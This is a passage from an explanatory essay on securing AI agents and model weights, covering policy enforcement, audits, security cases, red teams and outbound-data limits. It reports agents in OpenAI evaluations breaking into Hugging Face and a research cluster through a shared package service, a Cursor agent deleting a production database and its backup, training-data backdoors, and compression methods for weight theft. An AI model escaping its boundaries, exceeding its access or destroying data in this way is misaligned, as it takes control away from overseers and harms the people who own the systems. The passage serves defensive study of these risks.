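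The first two disagreements are security failures, and the third blocks legitimate work. A developer who cares only about secrecy could accept the third. But users soon find ways around an agent that keeps refusing reasonable requests, or ask for looser rules.

Nobody can check the criterion directly, because *N* doesn't come with a list of decisions. Somebody first has to work out which of this company's files and accounts "sensitive", "old" and "the team" refer to, and the instruction rarely specifies this. Two engineers may interpret the terms differently. A language model could act as the judge, but its verdicts are only probably right, and existing translators mostly rely on a single model's unvalidated output.

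Sampling gives only limited assurance that a policy is correct. Suppose people compare the policy with the instruction in 3,000 randomly chosen cases and find no disagreement. By the same reasoning as for the 790 sessions, the true rate of disagreement is probably below 0.1 per cent. An agent that makes 10,000 requests a day could still run into ten disagreements daily. An attacker would cause more, because he can look for cases in which the policy is wrong and steer the agent towards them.

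*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore treats the exact criterion as an ideal and calls for research on weaker versions. People might write instructions in a restricted form that leaves less room for interpretation, or researchers might find a way to limit how far a translator's rules can diverge from the instruction. Both are open problems, and solving them would not supply anything missing from the instruction.

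An alternative to translation is to have a second model judge each action. This handles words like "sensitive" far better than a list of labels does, but the model may judge the same case differently at different times, and attackers can search for wording that gets past both models. The paper accepts models as an additional layer but objects to relying on them alone. That seems right, mainly because people can read and test an explicit policy before the agent starts work. They can also tighten it safely, because removing a permission never allows a previously forbidden action as long as the rules' meaning and enforcement stay the same. Retraining a model, by contrast, may fix one mistake and introduce another.

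### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in internal evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The agents were working on their evaluation tasks, with some of the models' usual safeguards switched off, and no outside attacker was directing them.

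The other incident was a much simpler failure involving a single agent. According to Qu and colleagues, an agent made by Cursor erased the production database of the company PocketOS during a migration, along with the backup on the same storage volume.

| Incident | Boundary that people assumed | Rule that the system enforced | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, access to the internet | Agents can't reach outside systems | Agents may not connect to them directly | Model gap |
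| OpenAI, separate runs | Agents in different runs can't communicate | Each run stays in its own sandbox | Model gap |
| PocketOS | The agent changes only what the migration requires | The agent may do whatever its access allows | Requirement gap |

OpenAI's agents could use a shared service that supplied software packages. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this service could make requests to the internet on the agents' behalf, which made it a confused deputy like Tymshare's compiler. Agents in different runs could also write data to it and so pass messages to each other. The restrictions suited a service that only delivered packages, but the real one did more. This looks like a model gap, although it would be an evaluation gap if OpenAI's threat model had listed misuse of the service and a reviewer had overlooked it.

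At PocketOS, the owner clearly did not want to lose the database, but no enforced rule distinguished the changes the migration needed from deleting everything. A rule that agents may not delete backups would have been easy to write and would have had few drawbacks.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the Hugging Face breach to an incomplete boundary, and argues that a reference monitor has to cover shared services and indirect routes as well as direct connections. It rejects the conclusion some people draw from the breach, that no outer boundary can hold a sufficiently capable agent because the agent will eventually find a weakness. The paper's explanation fits the breach, but it is a weak general defence of outer boundaries, because anyone can blame any escape on an incomplete boundary afterwards. The paper also concedes that large, general-purpose services are hard to validate.

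The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers can make the boundary small enough to check. OpenAI's agents needed packages, but they may not have needed a service that passes data from one run to another or fetches whatever an agent requests. A read-only store of preselected packages would have done neither, but it would also have stopped an agent whenever its task required a package the store lacked.

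## Audits, certificates and workarounds

A developer's engineers can inspect the service that supplies packages to its agents to find out what else it does. Customers and regulators usually can't, so they rely on an auditor. An audit can give them good evidence that a company has and uses certain safeguards. But the company largely decides which safeguards the auditor examines, and an ordinary audit doesn't test whether a thief could get past them.

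### How an audit works

Business customers often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed SOC 2, and accounting firms carry out the audits. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and certification bodies check companies against it.

Suppose the developer with the weight store wants a SOC 2 report.

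1. The developer chooses the scope. It might include the service that answers customers and leave out the research machines, where staff keep copies of the weights for experiments. It also chooses among five sets of criteria, of which only security is compulsory.
2. Its managers describe the system and its controls, for example "two people approve every program that reads the weights", and state that these controls meet the criteria.
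3. The auditor interviews staff, watches them work and tests samples of records. For a Type 1 report, the auditor considers only whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether they operated over a period, usually between three and twelve months.
4. The auditor issues an opinion and, in a Type 2 report, lists the tests and any failures. The opinion can be favourable despite some failures if the auditor judges that the system met the criteria anyway.

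ISO 27001 focuses on how a company manages its risks. The company sets the scope, assesses its own risks, and gives a reason for including or excluding each of 93 controls (in the 2022 edition). The auditors review the company's documents, then check whether staff follow them. The certificate lasts three years, with shorter visits in between. A company may knowingly accept a risk, so a developer that considered an attack by a foreign state too unlikely to worry about could get a certificate without any defence against one.

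Both schemes sensibly leave much of the policy to the client, because a hospital and an AI developer need different controls. As with an EAL4 rating, customers have to look beyond the certificate to learn what the client left out.

Sampling limits what the auditor can find. Suppose staff approved 400 programs last year and the auditor checks 25 of them at random. If 16 of the 400 had only one approval, the auditor has about a 35 per cent chance of missing all 16. If only one program was improperly approved, the chance of missing it is 94 per cent. A sample is a reasonable way to check whether staff usually follow a rule, but a thief may need only one exception. A computer could check all 400 records instead.

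### What it means for a control to work

People use "the control works" for three different claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

| Claim about the two-person rule | Suitable evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It exists | A written rule and a setting in the software | Staff have an exemption that they use every day |
| It operates | Records of past approvals, each from two accounts | One person uses both accounts |
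| It stops an attacker | Someone tries to get a malicious program approved and fails | A more skilled attacker would succeed |

Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, warn against confusing the first two claims. A company can describe a safeguard well without using it, or follow a good practice it hasn't written down. Their software compares a company's written policies with the 1,007 controls in NIST's catalogue and marks each control as fully covered, partly covered or not covered. A policy might, for example, require regular reviews of who has access but not specify who does them or how often. On the documents of two real organisations, the software scored 88.5 and 82.3 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed and false matches. Tools like this could make it much cheaper to check a company's written policies, but they provide no evidence that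 the company follows them.

Companies are also unreliable judges of whether their own controls operate. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), compared American schemes that make companies follow security standards. The US health department at first relied mainly on health-care companies to assess their own protection of patient records. When it started auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors were also allowed to vouch for their own compliance until audits in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor authentication or did not adequately handle known vulnerabilities. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

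Independent checks can be poor too. Companies that handle payment cards have to pass automated scans for weaknesses in their networks. When researchers tested the scanners, some did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities. Mitch and colleagues report that some companies received certificates despite serious unresolved weaknesses.

### Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, intruders linked to China read the Microsoft-hosted email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US Secretary of Commerce. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Microsoft's cloud services had SOC 2 reports, ISO 27001 certificates and an authorisation under FedRAMP, the US government's scheme for approving cloud suppliers.

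In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents for the US government, published its findings on an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. When somebody logs in to Microsoft's email, an identity service issues a token and signs it with a secret key, and the mail service checks the signature. The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. They used it to sign their own tokens, and the mail service for businesses and governments accepted them.

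Two safeguards should have prevented this. The first was retiring the key, which Microsoft had meant to do in March 2021. But its staff replaced these keys by hand, and the company stopped replacing them that year after the procedure contributed to a large outage. It had no automated way to replace keys and no alarm for keys that were too old. The second was a check in the mail service, which should have rejected any consumer key presented for a business account. According to Microsoft, the service's developers had wrongly assumed that a shared software library made this check.

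Microsoft's security checks had therefore accepted a system that broke its own rules, which is an evaluation gap. State Department staff, not Microsoft, discovered the theft, using an alert they had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert relied on detailed logs that Microsoft provided only with a more expensive licence.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It also criticised the company's public statements. In September 2023 Microsoft had suggested that the key probably leaked through a file saved after a software crash. The company later found no evidence that any such file had contained the key, but it did not correct its statement until March 2024, and it still did not know how the intruders had got the key.

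The auditors may still have done what the schemes required. They sampled controls across a very large system, and the intruders needed only one old key. The Board's remedies included special reviews of FedRAMP suppliers in serious cases, in addition to routine ones.

### Why people work around rules

Microsoft stopped replacing its keys because doing so had interrupted its service. Employees make similar decisions on a smaller scale. In interviews for *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security rules. They found that people weigh a rule's drawbacks for themselves, such as lost time, against its benefits to themselves and the company. Each person will put up with a limited amount of effort for the company's sake, which the researchers called a compliance budget. Once the rules have used it up,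 people are much less likely to follow further rules.

Suppose an engineer at the AI developer tolerates 30 minutes of security work a day. Logging in and locking equipment away take 10 minutes, and each second approval takes 8, so he can make two requests a day within his budget. On a day with six requests, he would need 58 minutes, so he asks a colleague for her password and approves his own programs. The store still checks for two accounts and finds them. A real compliance budget varies with how useful a rule seems and how colleagues behave, but the example shows why an additional rule can weaken an existing one.

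In *Learning from "Shadow Security"* (2014), Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse analysed 118 interviews with employees of a large multinational company and found that people who break a rule often still care about security. Earlier research had mostly divided people into those who comply and those who don't. The interviews revealed another group, who felt unable to follow the official policy and devised their own protection instead. The researchers called this shadow security, because the official security staff usually don't know about it. At the AI developer, a team that finds the approved way of sharing files too slow might put the files on its own server, with a password it considers strong.

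The researchers recommended that companies learn from such workarounds instead of just trying to stop them, because a workaround shows where a rule conflicts with the work. This is good advice when an approval process is slow, because the developer can speed it up. It is riskier when staff misjudge the threat. The team may choose a password that would keep out a curious colleague without realising that a foreign intelligence service wants the files.

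Both studies relied on what employees said, at no more than three companies in total, so they can explain why people break rules but can't show how often they do it or how many thefts result. The explanation still matters for audits, because an auditor who examines the official file-sharing system will find that it works correctly and may never hear of the team's server.

Whole organisations behave the same way. Mitch and colleagues mention that FedRAMP was so slow to approve suppliers that some federal agencies used services without approval. Managers can also write a workaround into the official policy. They might ask for protection against a state, learn that it requires isolating the machines that hold the weights, and refuse because isolation would slow down research. They then adopt stricter firewall settings and describe these as equivalent, which hides what the settings leave unprotected.

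Some substitutes are as good as the measures they replace. The payment card standard lets a company use an alternative to a required measure if it can show that the alternative achieves the same objective, and a shop with unusual equipment may need this freedom. Much depends on who judges whether the company has shown this, and for the AI developer, that should be somebody who doesn't have to meet the research deadlines.

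### Evidence that controls work

Despite these failures, controls stop many attacks. In 2019 Google published figures on how well different login checks kept strangers from taking over accounts.

| Extra check at login | Automated attacks blocked | Bulk phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
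| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An auditor could truthfully record "extra check at login" for all three methods, although the first let through almost a quarter of the targeted attacks. Security keys stopped every attack Google observed, but that result does not cover an intruder who takes over the owner's computer after she has logged in, or one who signs his own tokens, as Microsoft's intruders did.

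Multifactor authentication protects a whole company less than it protects a single account. Microsoft's researchers estimated in 2023 that it reduces an account's risk of compromise by about 99 per cent. In the same year, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later insurance claims, and found that companies using multifactor authentication wherever it mattered were only 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack. Both results can be right, because an attacker who fails to get into one account can try another, or exploit a flaw in a server that doesn't require a login. In Marsh McLennan's data, companies that automatically applied secure settings to their servers and other systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident.

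Certification is also associated with fewer losses. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme, requires five basic kinds of protection, such as firewalls and prompt software updates. The government reports that organisations with these controls make 92 per cent fewer claims on their cyber insurance.

However, careful companies are more likely to get certified. Suppose a certificate has no effect on claims. Of 1,000 companies, half are careful and have a 2 per cent chance of making a claim each year, while the other half are careless and have a 10 per cent chance. If 400 careful companies and 50 careless ones get certificates, the 450 certified companies will make about 13 claims, a rate of 2.9 per cent. The 550 others will make about 47, a rate of 8.5 per cent. The certified companies' claim rate is 66 per cent lower only because a larger share of them are careful.

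Selection this strong could explain much of the British figure but not all of it. Even if every careful company in the example had a certificate and no careless one did, the difference would be only 80 per cent. The controls themselves therefore plausibly prevent losses, especially since installing updates fixes the old flaws that some attacks exploit. To measure the effect properly, researchers would have to assign the controls at random, or at least compare similar companies before and after they adopted them.

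These figures are good evidence that basic controls work against common crime, which is roughly what RAND's SL1 and SL2 cover. They are much weaker evidence about SL4 and SL5, because states rarely attack most companies that buy cyber insurance, and a company makes no claim for a theft it hasn't noticed. A developer that skipped the basic measures because they can't stop a state would still be making a mistake, since ordinary criminals could then steal the weights too.

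### Outside checks on AI developers

Mitch and colleagues identified four things a compliance scheme needs: an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify that companies meet them; and a way to enforce them. When one was weak, companies complied less. The health department, for instance, at one point had just 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

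A detailed rule such as "build a fence" is easy to check but makes little sense for a laboratory in the middle of a university campus, where locks on the building would protect dangerous chemicals better. A rule that states only the objective allows different measures at different sites, but somebody then has to judge whether each company's plan is good enough. Mitch and colleagues could not determine which approach produces better security, because too little information is public about how secure the regulated companies are.

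In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers. The requirement, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the annual audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

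Each developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including how it protects unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law, describes any important deviations and assesses its internal controls in detail. The law does not require the auditor to test whether somebody could steal the weights.

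The audit will therefore mostly establish whether controls exist and operate. A developer also has an incentive to promise little. If it commits in its framework to two approvals for every program that reads the weights, the auditor can find a program with only one approval, but there is much less to find if it promises only "access controls in line with industry practice". Publishing the framework reduces this incentive somewhat, because customers and critics can read it and the developer must justify any material change within 30 days. The auditor can also criticise weak internal controls.

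The rules on independence are stricter than in many commercial audits. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. This access makes the auditor another person a spy might recruit, so the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

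The law will produce less information about actual thefts. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a theft of model weights counts as one only if it leads to death or bodily injury or meets another part of the definition, such as harm from a catastrophic risk. A developer could lose its best model to a foreign state and have no duty under this provision to tell Illinois. Penalties are also modest. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so bad publicity may be the greater deterrent.

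Other schemes announced in September 2026 differ in what outsiders would inspect.

| Scheme | What outsiders would inspect | Controls or outcomes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's auditor registry | The state oversees the auditors, including their independence | Neither, since it sets rules for auditors and not for developers' security | Compulsory registration from 2029 |
| California's verification organisations | AI systems and their safety risks | Depends on methods that the state and its working groups have yet to develop | Voluntary |
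| White House accord | An external auditor would check the signatories, which also promise internal controls | Mainly controls | Voluntary, with no legal force |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Outside experts would work inside the companies | Possibly both, depending on their access and task | Company commitments |

California's registry addresses the overseer's competence and independence more than the other elements. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a digest of the law, auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company they are auditing, and anyone can report auditors' misconduct to the state. The California State Assembly described an earlier version of the bill that covered only audits required by another state law. Unlike Illinois, California doesn't yet require annual audits of AI developers, so the registry is largely preparation for later laws.

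A separate law provides for the verification organisations. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes a voluntary scheme in which these organisations must show expertise and use credible methods. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she expects mandatory audits to follow, and that safety audits work best against defined expectations. OpenAI welcomed the Californian laws but said it would prefer a federal requirement for independent technical assessments.

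The embedded evaluators could learn things that an annual auditor would miss, because they work in the building every day. They may hear about the team's private server or notice that engineers share passwords before a deadline. But they can also become too friendly with the people they work beside. If their task is to study dangerous abilities in models, they may never examine how the company stores its weights, so the promise of access would be much more useful if it explicitly made security part of their job.

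The strictest option that Mitch and colleagues set out for AI developers comes closest to testing outcomes. Congress would make security standards compulsory for high-risk developers, and the government would carry out audits and inspections and also try to break in. Mitch and colleagues expect this option to give the most protection against states and to cost the industry the most. A voluntary scheme would cost less, but developers could leave or stay out, and whoever ran it would be tempted to keep the requirements light to get developers to join.

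## What assurance an AI developer can obtain

The theft of a developer's model weights shows that its security was inadequate, but no observation can show that its security is adequate. A year without a theft looks the same whether the defences are sound or thieves have not yet found a way in. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) works out what follows from this asymmetry. The argument limits what a developer can honestly claim about the security of its weights, but it also helps identify the claims worth making.

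### Claims that a theft can refute

Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, begins with predictions that have no date. If an expert warns that somebody will eventually guess a six-character password, no period of safe use can prove the expert wrong, because somebody may still guess it later. Herley had used such a password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident.

Observation can't refute a claim that some safeguard is necessary. Suppose an expert tells the developer that its weights can't be secure unless fewer than 20 people have access to them. Refuting this would require finding a store that is secure even though, say, 50 people have access, and nobody can observe that a store is secure. But a single theft from a store that fewer than 20 people can access would refute a claim that this limit is sufficient.

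Lists of safeguards tend to grow because a new attack is a reason to add a measure, but no event is a reason to remove one. RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should be allowed access to model weights, and by Herley's argument, no experience could have proved those who favored stricter limits wrong.

Herley makes the same objection to the weaker claim that a measure improves security. The objection seems too strong for common attacks, because Google could count how many account takeovers each of its login checks stopped. The objection is much harder to answer for a store of model weights, which a foreign state may seriously attack only once or twice.

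He also assumes that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. That is reasonable for an emptied bank account, but a thief who copies model weights leaves the original file in place, so the theft can go unnoticed. A developer's claim can therefore be false for years while everyone in the company believes it.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares security to science and mathematics, where people improve their theories by finding counterexamples. On this view, a developer should state its claim precisely enough for an attack to refute it, and repair the claim when one does. Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* found little clarity about what "scientific" means in security research, but a refutable claim is a reasonable minimum standard.

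### A security case for the weight store

A refutable claim has to name the asset, the attacker, the period and the assumptions. For the 2-terabyte weight store, the developer might write: "During 2027, there is at most a 5 per cent chance that a criminal group, a commercial spy or a single employee obtains a working copy of the weights, provided the listed assumptions hold." This is less impressive than "we have SL3 security", but a reader can see that it does not cover foreign states or two employees working together.

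The developer then needs an argument for the claim. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes a common format, in which the developer breaks the claim into smaller claims that people can check, attaches evidence to each, and explains why the evidence supports it and under what conditions. When the claim is about security, the result is called a security case.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
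|---|---|---|
| Only approved programs read the store | A proof of the checking code, and failed attempts to pass off altered programs | Nobody has stolen the signing keys or altered the processor |
| No approved program sends out a working copy | Two people's review of each program, and weekly tests of the limit on outbound data | The reviewers are not working together, and every connection passes through the limiter |
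| Nobody carries a copy out of the building | A register of copies, encrypted backups, searches for devices | The register is complete, and the storage firm has no keys |
| Whatever slips out under the limit is useless | Experiments on compressing the model | No thief has a much better method of compression |

The argument is that a thief has to read the store, send the weights out or carry them out, and that each of these will probably fail. A critic who knows of another route can point out that the table omits it. The contractor's modem and the courier's disks would each have violated an assumption in the right-hand column, so the developer would have had a reason to look for them.

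The claim lapses when one of its assumptions fails. If an inspector finds an unauthorised modem, for example, the developer should withdraw the claim until it has removed the modem and checked what passed through it, even if there is no sign of theft.

A security case can still be wrong, and its author has an interest in its success. Someone who wants to find flaws in it should review it before customers or regulators see it.

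The claim also covers only theft. In *AI Integrity* (2026), Banerjee and Aarne examine attackers who tamper with a model instead of stealing it, for example by giving it a backdoor that a trigger phrase activates, or a hidden loyalty to the attacker. They cite an experiment at Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to create a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. This attack only sends data into the company, so a limit on outbound data does not stop it. A developer that wants to promise customers an untampered model needs a separate claim, with evidence about its training data and about who can change the weights.

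### What failed attacks show

The most direct evidence for a figure like 5 per cent would come from a red team, a group of friendly attackers who try to steal the weights. If they make 30 independent attempts and all of them fail, the developer can say with 95 per cent confidence that an attempt succeeds at most 9.5 per cent of the time (0.905³⁰ is about 5 per cent). The reasoning is the same as for the 790 sessions of attacks on the banking agent.

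That is a weak result if attackers can try repeatedly. At a success rate of 9.5 per cent, the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.905¹⁰, or about 63 per cent. The red team would have to fail about 285 times in a row to show, with the same confidence, that this chance is at most 10 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that real attackers resemble the testers and that the attempts are independent. If nobody on the team knows how to attack the chips, all 30 attempts may fail for that one reason. A hired team will not threaten an employee's family, although extortion is among the methods RAND lists.

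RAND's conditions for red teams help with part of this. From SL3 upwards, the developer must pay an elite outside team well and give it the design, the source code, employees' credentials and any other access it needs for a test. If the team still fails to break in, that is stronger evidence of security than a failure by a team without this access, because a real thief would have to obtain the access first. At SL4, the team must also have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services.

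RAND also recommends putting a program inside the SL4 store that constantly tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. It can easily make thousands of attempts, and it would probably have found the contractor's modem if it had tested every connection on the machine. But it tries only the routes its programmers thought of.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and deception. Banerjee and Aarne also want intelligence agencies to test AI companies' infrastructure. Such teams would be much more like the attackers developers fear most. But at four exercises a year, 30 failures would take seven and a half years, and by then the developer would have replaced most of the system the first teams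 attacked.

Red teams are better at refuting claims than at supporting them. One successful attack shows that a smaller claim in the security case is false, and the team can explain exactly how it got in.

### Independent layers

Since nobody can test a whole system hundreds of times, engineers often estimate its strength from its parts. RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer is independent if the security team believes it would hold even if an attacker completely defeated all the others.

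If an attacker gets through each of four layers 10 per cent of the time, and the failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 attacks (0.1⁴). A red team could not come close to confirming a rate this low. The estimate is also fragile, because layers often share a point of failure. One administrator may be able to change the settings of all four, or they may all rely on the same login service.

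Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that some shared cause defeats every layer at once.

| Attacker's chance against each layer | Shared cause | All four layers fail | All eight layers fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.01% | 1.00% |
| 50% | None | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1% | 7.2% | 1.4% |

Against the weaker attacker, the shared cause makes a total failure about a hundred times more likely, and four extra layers don't reduce that risk. The developer would gain more by dividing the administrator's powers. Against an attacker who gets through each layer half the time, the extra layers reduce the risk from 7.2 to 1.4 per cent. RAND asks for more layers at the higher levels because states have many unpublished flaws to use. The table supports this as long as the new layers don't share the old ones' weaknesses.

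RAND wants reviewers to test each layer separately and to treat the failure of any one as a failure of the whole system. This prevents a developer from excusing a weak layer by pointing to the others. But reviewers who test the layers one at a time may not notice that the same person controls them all, so somebody also has to trace who and what each layer depends on. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies this to links between sites by requiring two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the data.

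### Limits on outbound data

A physical limit on how fast data can leave is attractive because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Thiergart and colleagues describe it as a hard cap that still restricts theft when other defences fail unnoticed. Copying a 2-terabyte model would take 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, but 6.3 years at 10 kilobytes a second, by which time the model would be worth little.

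However, the thief does not need the whole file. RAND advises developers to assume that he will copy only 4 bits of each weight, because models still work fairly well at that precision. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed weights much further. Ordinary compression has to leave a model that runs efficiently, but a thief can accept a damaged one and repair it later with some extra training.

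Researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion weights to 1.15 bits per weight, which they describe as 16-fold compression. They then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used to train the original. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only 1.6 per cent. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same training, so the knowledge had come from the compressed file.

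The evidence for compression of 100-fold or more is weaker. For a 70-billion-weight model, Brown and colleagues rely on how closely the compressed weights match the originals rather than on a test of the restored model. But larger models appeared easier to compress, so a developer shouldn't assume that its own model can't be compressed that much.

Brown and colleagues also estimate a thief's chance of finishing unnoticed, assuming that the defender has a fixed chance of detecting him each day. The last column below uses their formula with a 1 per cent daily chance of detection. The first row assumes 16 bits per weight.

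| What the thief copies | Size | Time at 1 MB a second | Time at 10 KB a second | Chance of finishing unnoticed at 10 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 2 TB | 23 days | 6.3 years | Almost none |
| 4 bits per weight | 500 GB | 6 days | 1.6 years | 0.3% |
| 16-fold compression | 125 GB | 35 hours | 145 days | 23% |
| 100-fold compression | 20 GB | 6 hours | 23 days | 79% |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | Instant | Instant | Almost certain |

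The daily chance is the weakest part of this estimate. If the company's monitoring can't detect the thief's method at all, waiting another hundred days makes no difference.

A limit of 10 kilobytes a second therefore supports the developer's claim for 2027 only if its model cannot be heavily compressed. The limit would have to be about 630 bytes a second to prevent even a 20-gigabyte copy from being sent out within a year.

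RAND suggests that all the connections from an SL4 store together should carry no more than about 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year. For this store the limit is 100 gigabytes, enough to send out the copy compressed 100-fold in 73 days. But RAND also tells developers to assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller than they appear. A tenfold reduction lowers the limit to 10 gigabytes a year, and the same copy then takes two years.

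RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would greatly disrupt it. Both groups may have been right about different uses. A research store that sends out only test scores needs very little capacity. The service in the earlier example sends customers a terabyte of answers a day, so a thief who replaced the answers with weights could get the 16-fold copy out in three hours.

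The developer can narrow this gap by compressing the answers. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues had a model shorten its answers and then encoded the result, which reduced the text to about 3 per cent of its original size. A less valuable model outside the protected area could decode the answers for customers. The developer could then lower the limit from 1 terabyte to 30 gigabytes a day, and the thief would need four days instead of three hours. This gives the security staff more time to notice the theft, but it does not guarantee security for a year.

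The SL5 draft avoids the problem by allowing no public connection to the protected network, which is mainly used to run a model that does AI research inside the company. Thiergart and colleagues suggest reducing the outbound data further, for example by removing the model's reasoning from its answers or by sending out only an experiment plan for weaker models to carry out. They warn that limiting outbound data works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs that have to leave, and that developers otherwise need different controls.

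As with covert channels, no practical limit protects secrets as small as an encryption key or a better training method. Rinberg and colleagues also show that an answer may need very little data. They let Anthropic's small model Haiku ask its large model Opus ten yes-or-no questions about each problem, so only ten bits passed from Opus to Haiku. Depending on the test, Haiku then solved between 7 and 72 per cent of the problems it had failed but a larger model had solved.

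That result is less alarming than it sounds, because Haiku also improved when it answered its own questions. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 19 per cent alone and 23 per cent with Opus's help, and on harder competition problems it did better alone than with help. Ten bits can help with one problem but are too few to let anyone copy the model.

### Whether anyone can keep out a state

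Some people who expect AI to speed up AI research many times over want security strong enough to give an 80 to 90 per cent chance that a leading state would fail to steal the weights within two years, even if the theft were among its top-priority cyber operations.

Sceptics reply that no known measures could protect a file in constant use against such an effort, and that RAND's list leaves out standard methods of espionage. They also doubt that companies would adopt the list, because isolation on that scale would come close to shutting the companies down, and they think companies would more likely install something weaker. They would rather companies prepared for the theft, but they expect resistance to that too, because it means admitting that prevention will probably fail.

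The arithmetic supports the sceptics' doubts about evidence. If the state makes ten independent attempts in the two years, the developer needs a 98 to 99 per cent chance of defeating each one to reach the target. Confirming this would take about 135 to 285 consecutive failures by teams as good as the state's own. No developer will ever have such evidence, so any claim that a system has reached the target is a judgement.

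But a lack of proof that a system would hold doesn't show that it would fall. Herley's argument applies to the sceptics as well, because if a store survives two years, they can say that the state never really tried, or that it succeeded and nobody noticed. Their case is stronger on what companies will tolerate, which people can observe.

The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the draft standard, aims to give developers the option of SL5 rather than a guarantee of it. It wants them to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch SL5 on within six months of deciding to. A model that turns out to be unexpectedly dangerous would therefore spend up to six months under weaker protection.

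Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, thinks companies won't close this gap by themselves. A company suffers only part of the harm from a theft, and it falls behind its competitors if it alone slows down for security. Nevo therefore proposes a national effort over two to three years, with the White House coordinating the agencies. The effort would cover software, hardware, staff, buildings and shared services such as red teams and threat intelligence.

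The largest item is a set of government-owned data centres built to SL5. Companies would help run them, much as contractors help run the national laboratories. Nevo expects the centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. Small pilot sites would come first. They would run finished models but not train new ones, and in an emergency they could take in a model whose dangers became clear only after training.

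Nevo's plan answers the objection about adoption better than a voluntary standard does, because the government could build the sites before any company agreed to use them. It doesn't settle whether the sites would keep out the strongest states. They could be worth building even if such a state eventually got in, because a model that takes two years to steal instead of two months is more out of date when the thief gets it.

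### What developers claimed in 2026

The leading developers fell well short of this in 2026. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on how they protect their internal models, puts their security at roughly SL3, which is too weak to stop attacks by states.

The essay's account of Anthropic relies largely on the company's own documents. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic described a system that lets computers run only approved programs, which is an SL4 measure. It also described limits on outbound data, but the network enforces these limits, whereas SL4 calls for hardware to do so. An intruder who takes control of the network equipment may be able to raise a limit that is only a setting. OpenAI may be taking similar steps, according to the essay, but has published less about them.

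The promises about future models are vaguer. OpenAI's framework requires additional security for models that reach its "Critical" level of capability, even during development and even if OpenAI never releases them, but it gives few details of what that security would involve. Nevo had earlier found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

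These statements are more informative to an engineer than "we take security seriously". But a list of measures doesn't specify a time period, a probability or any assumptions, so a theft would not clearly show that any of it was false.

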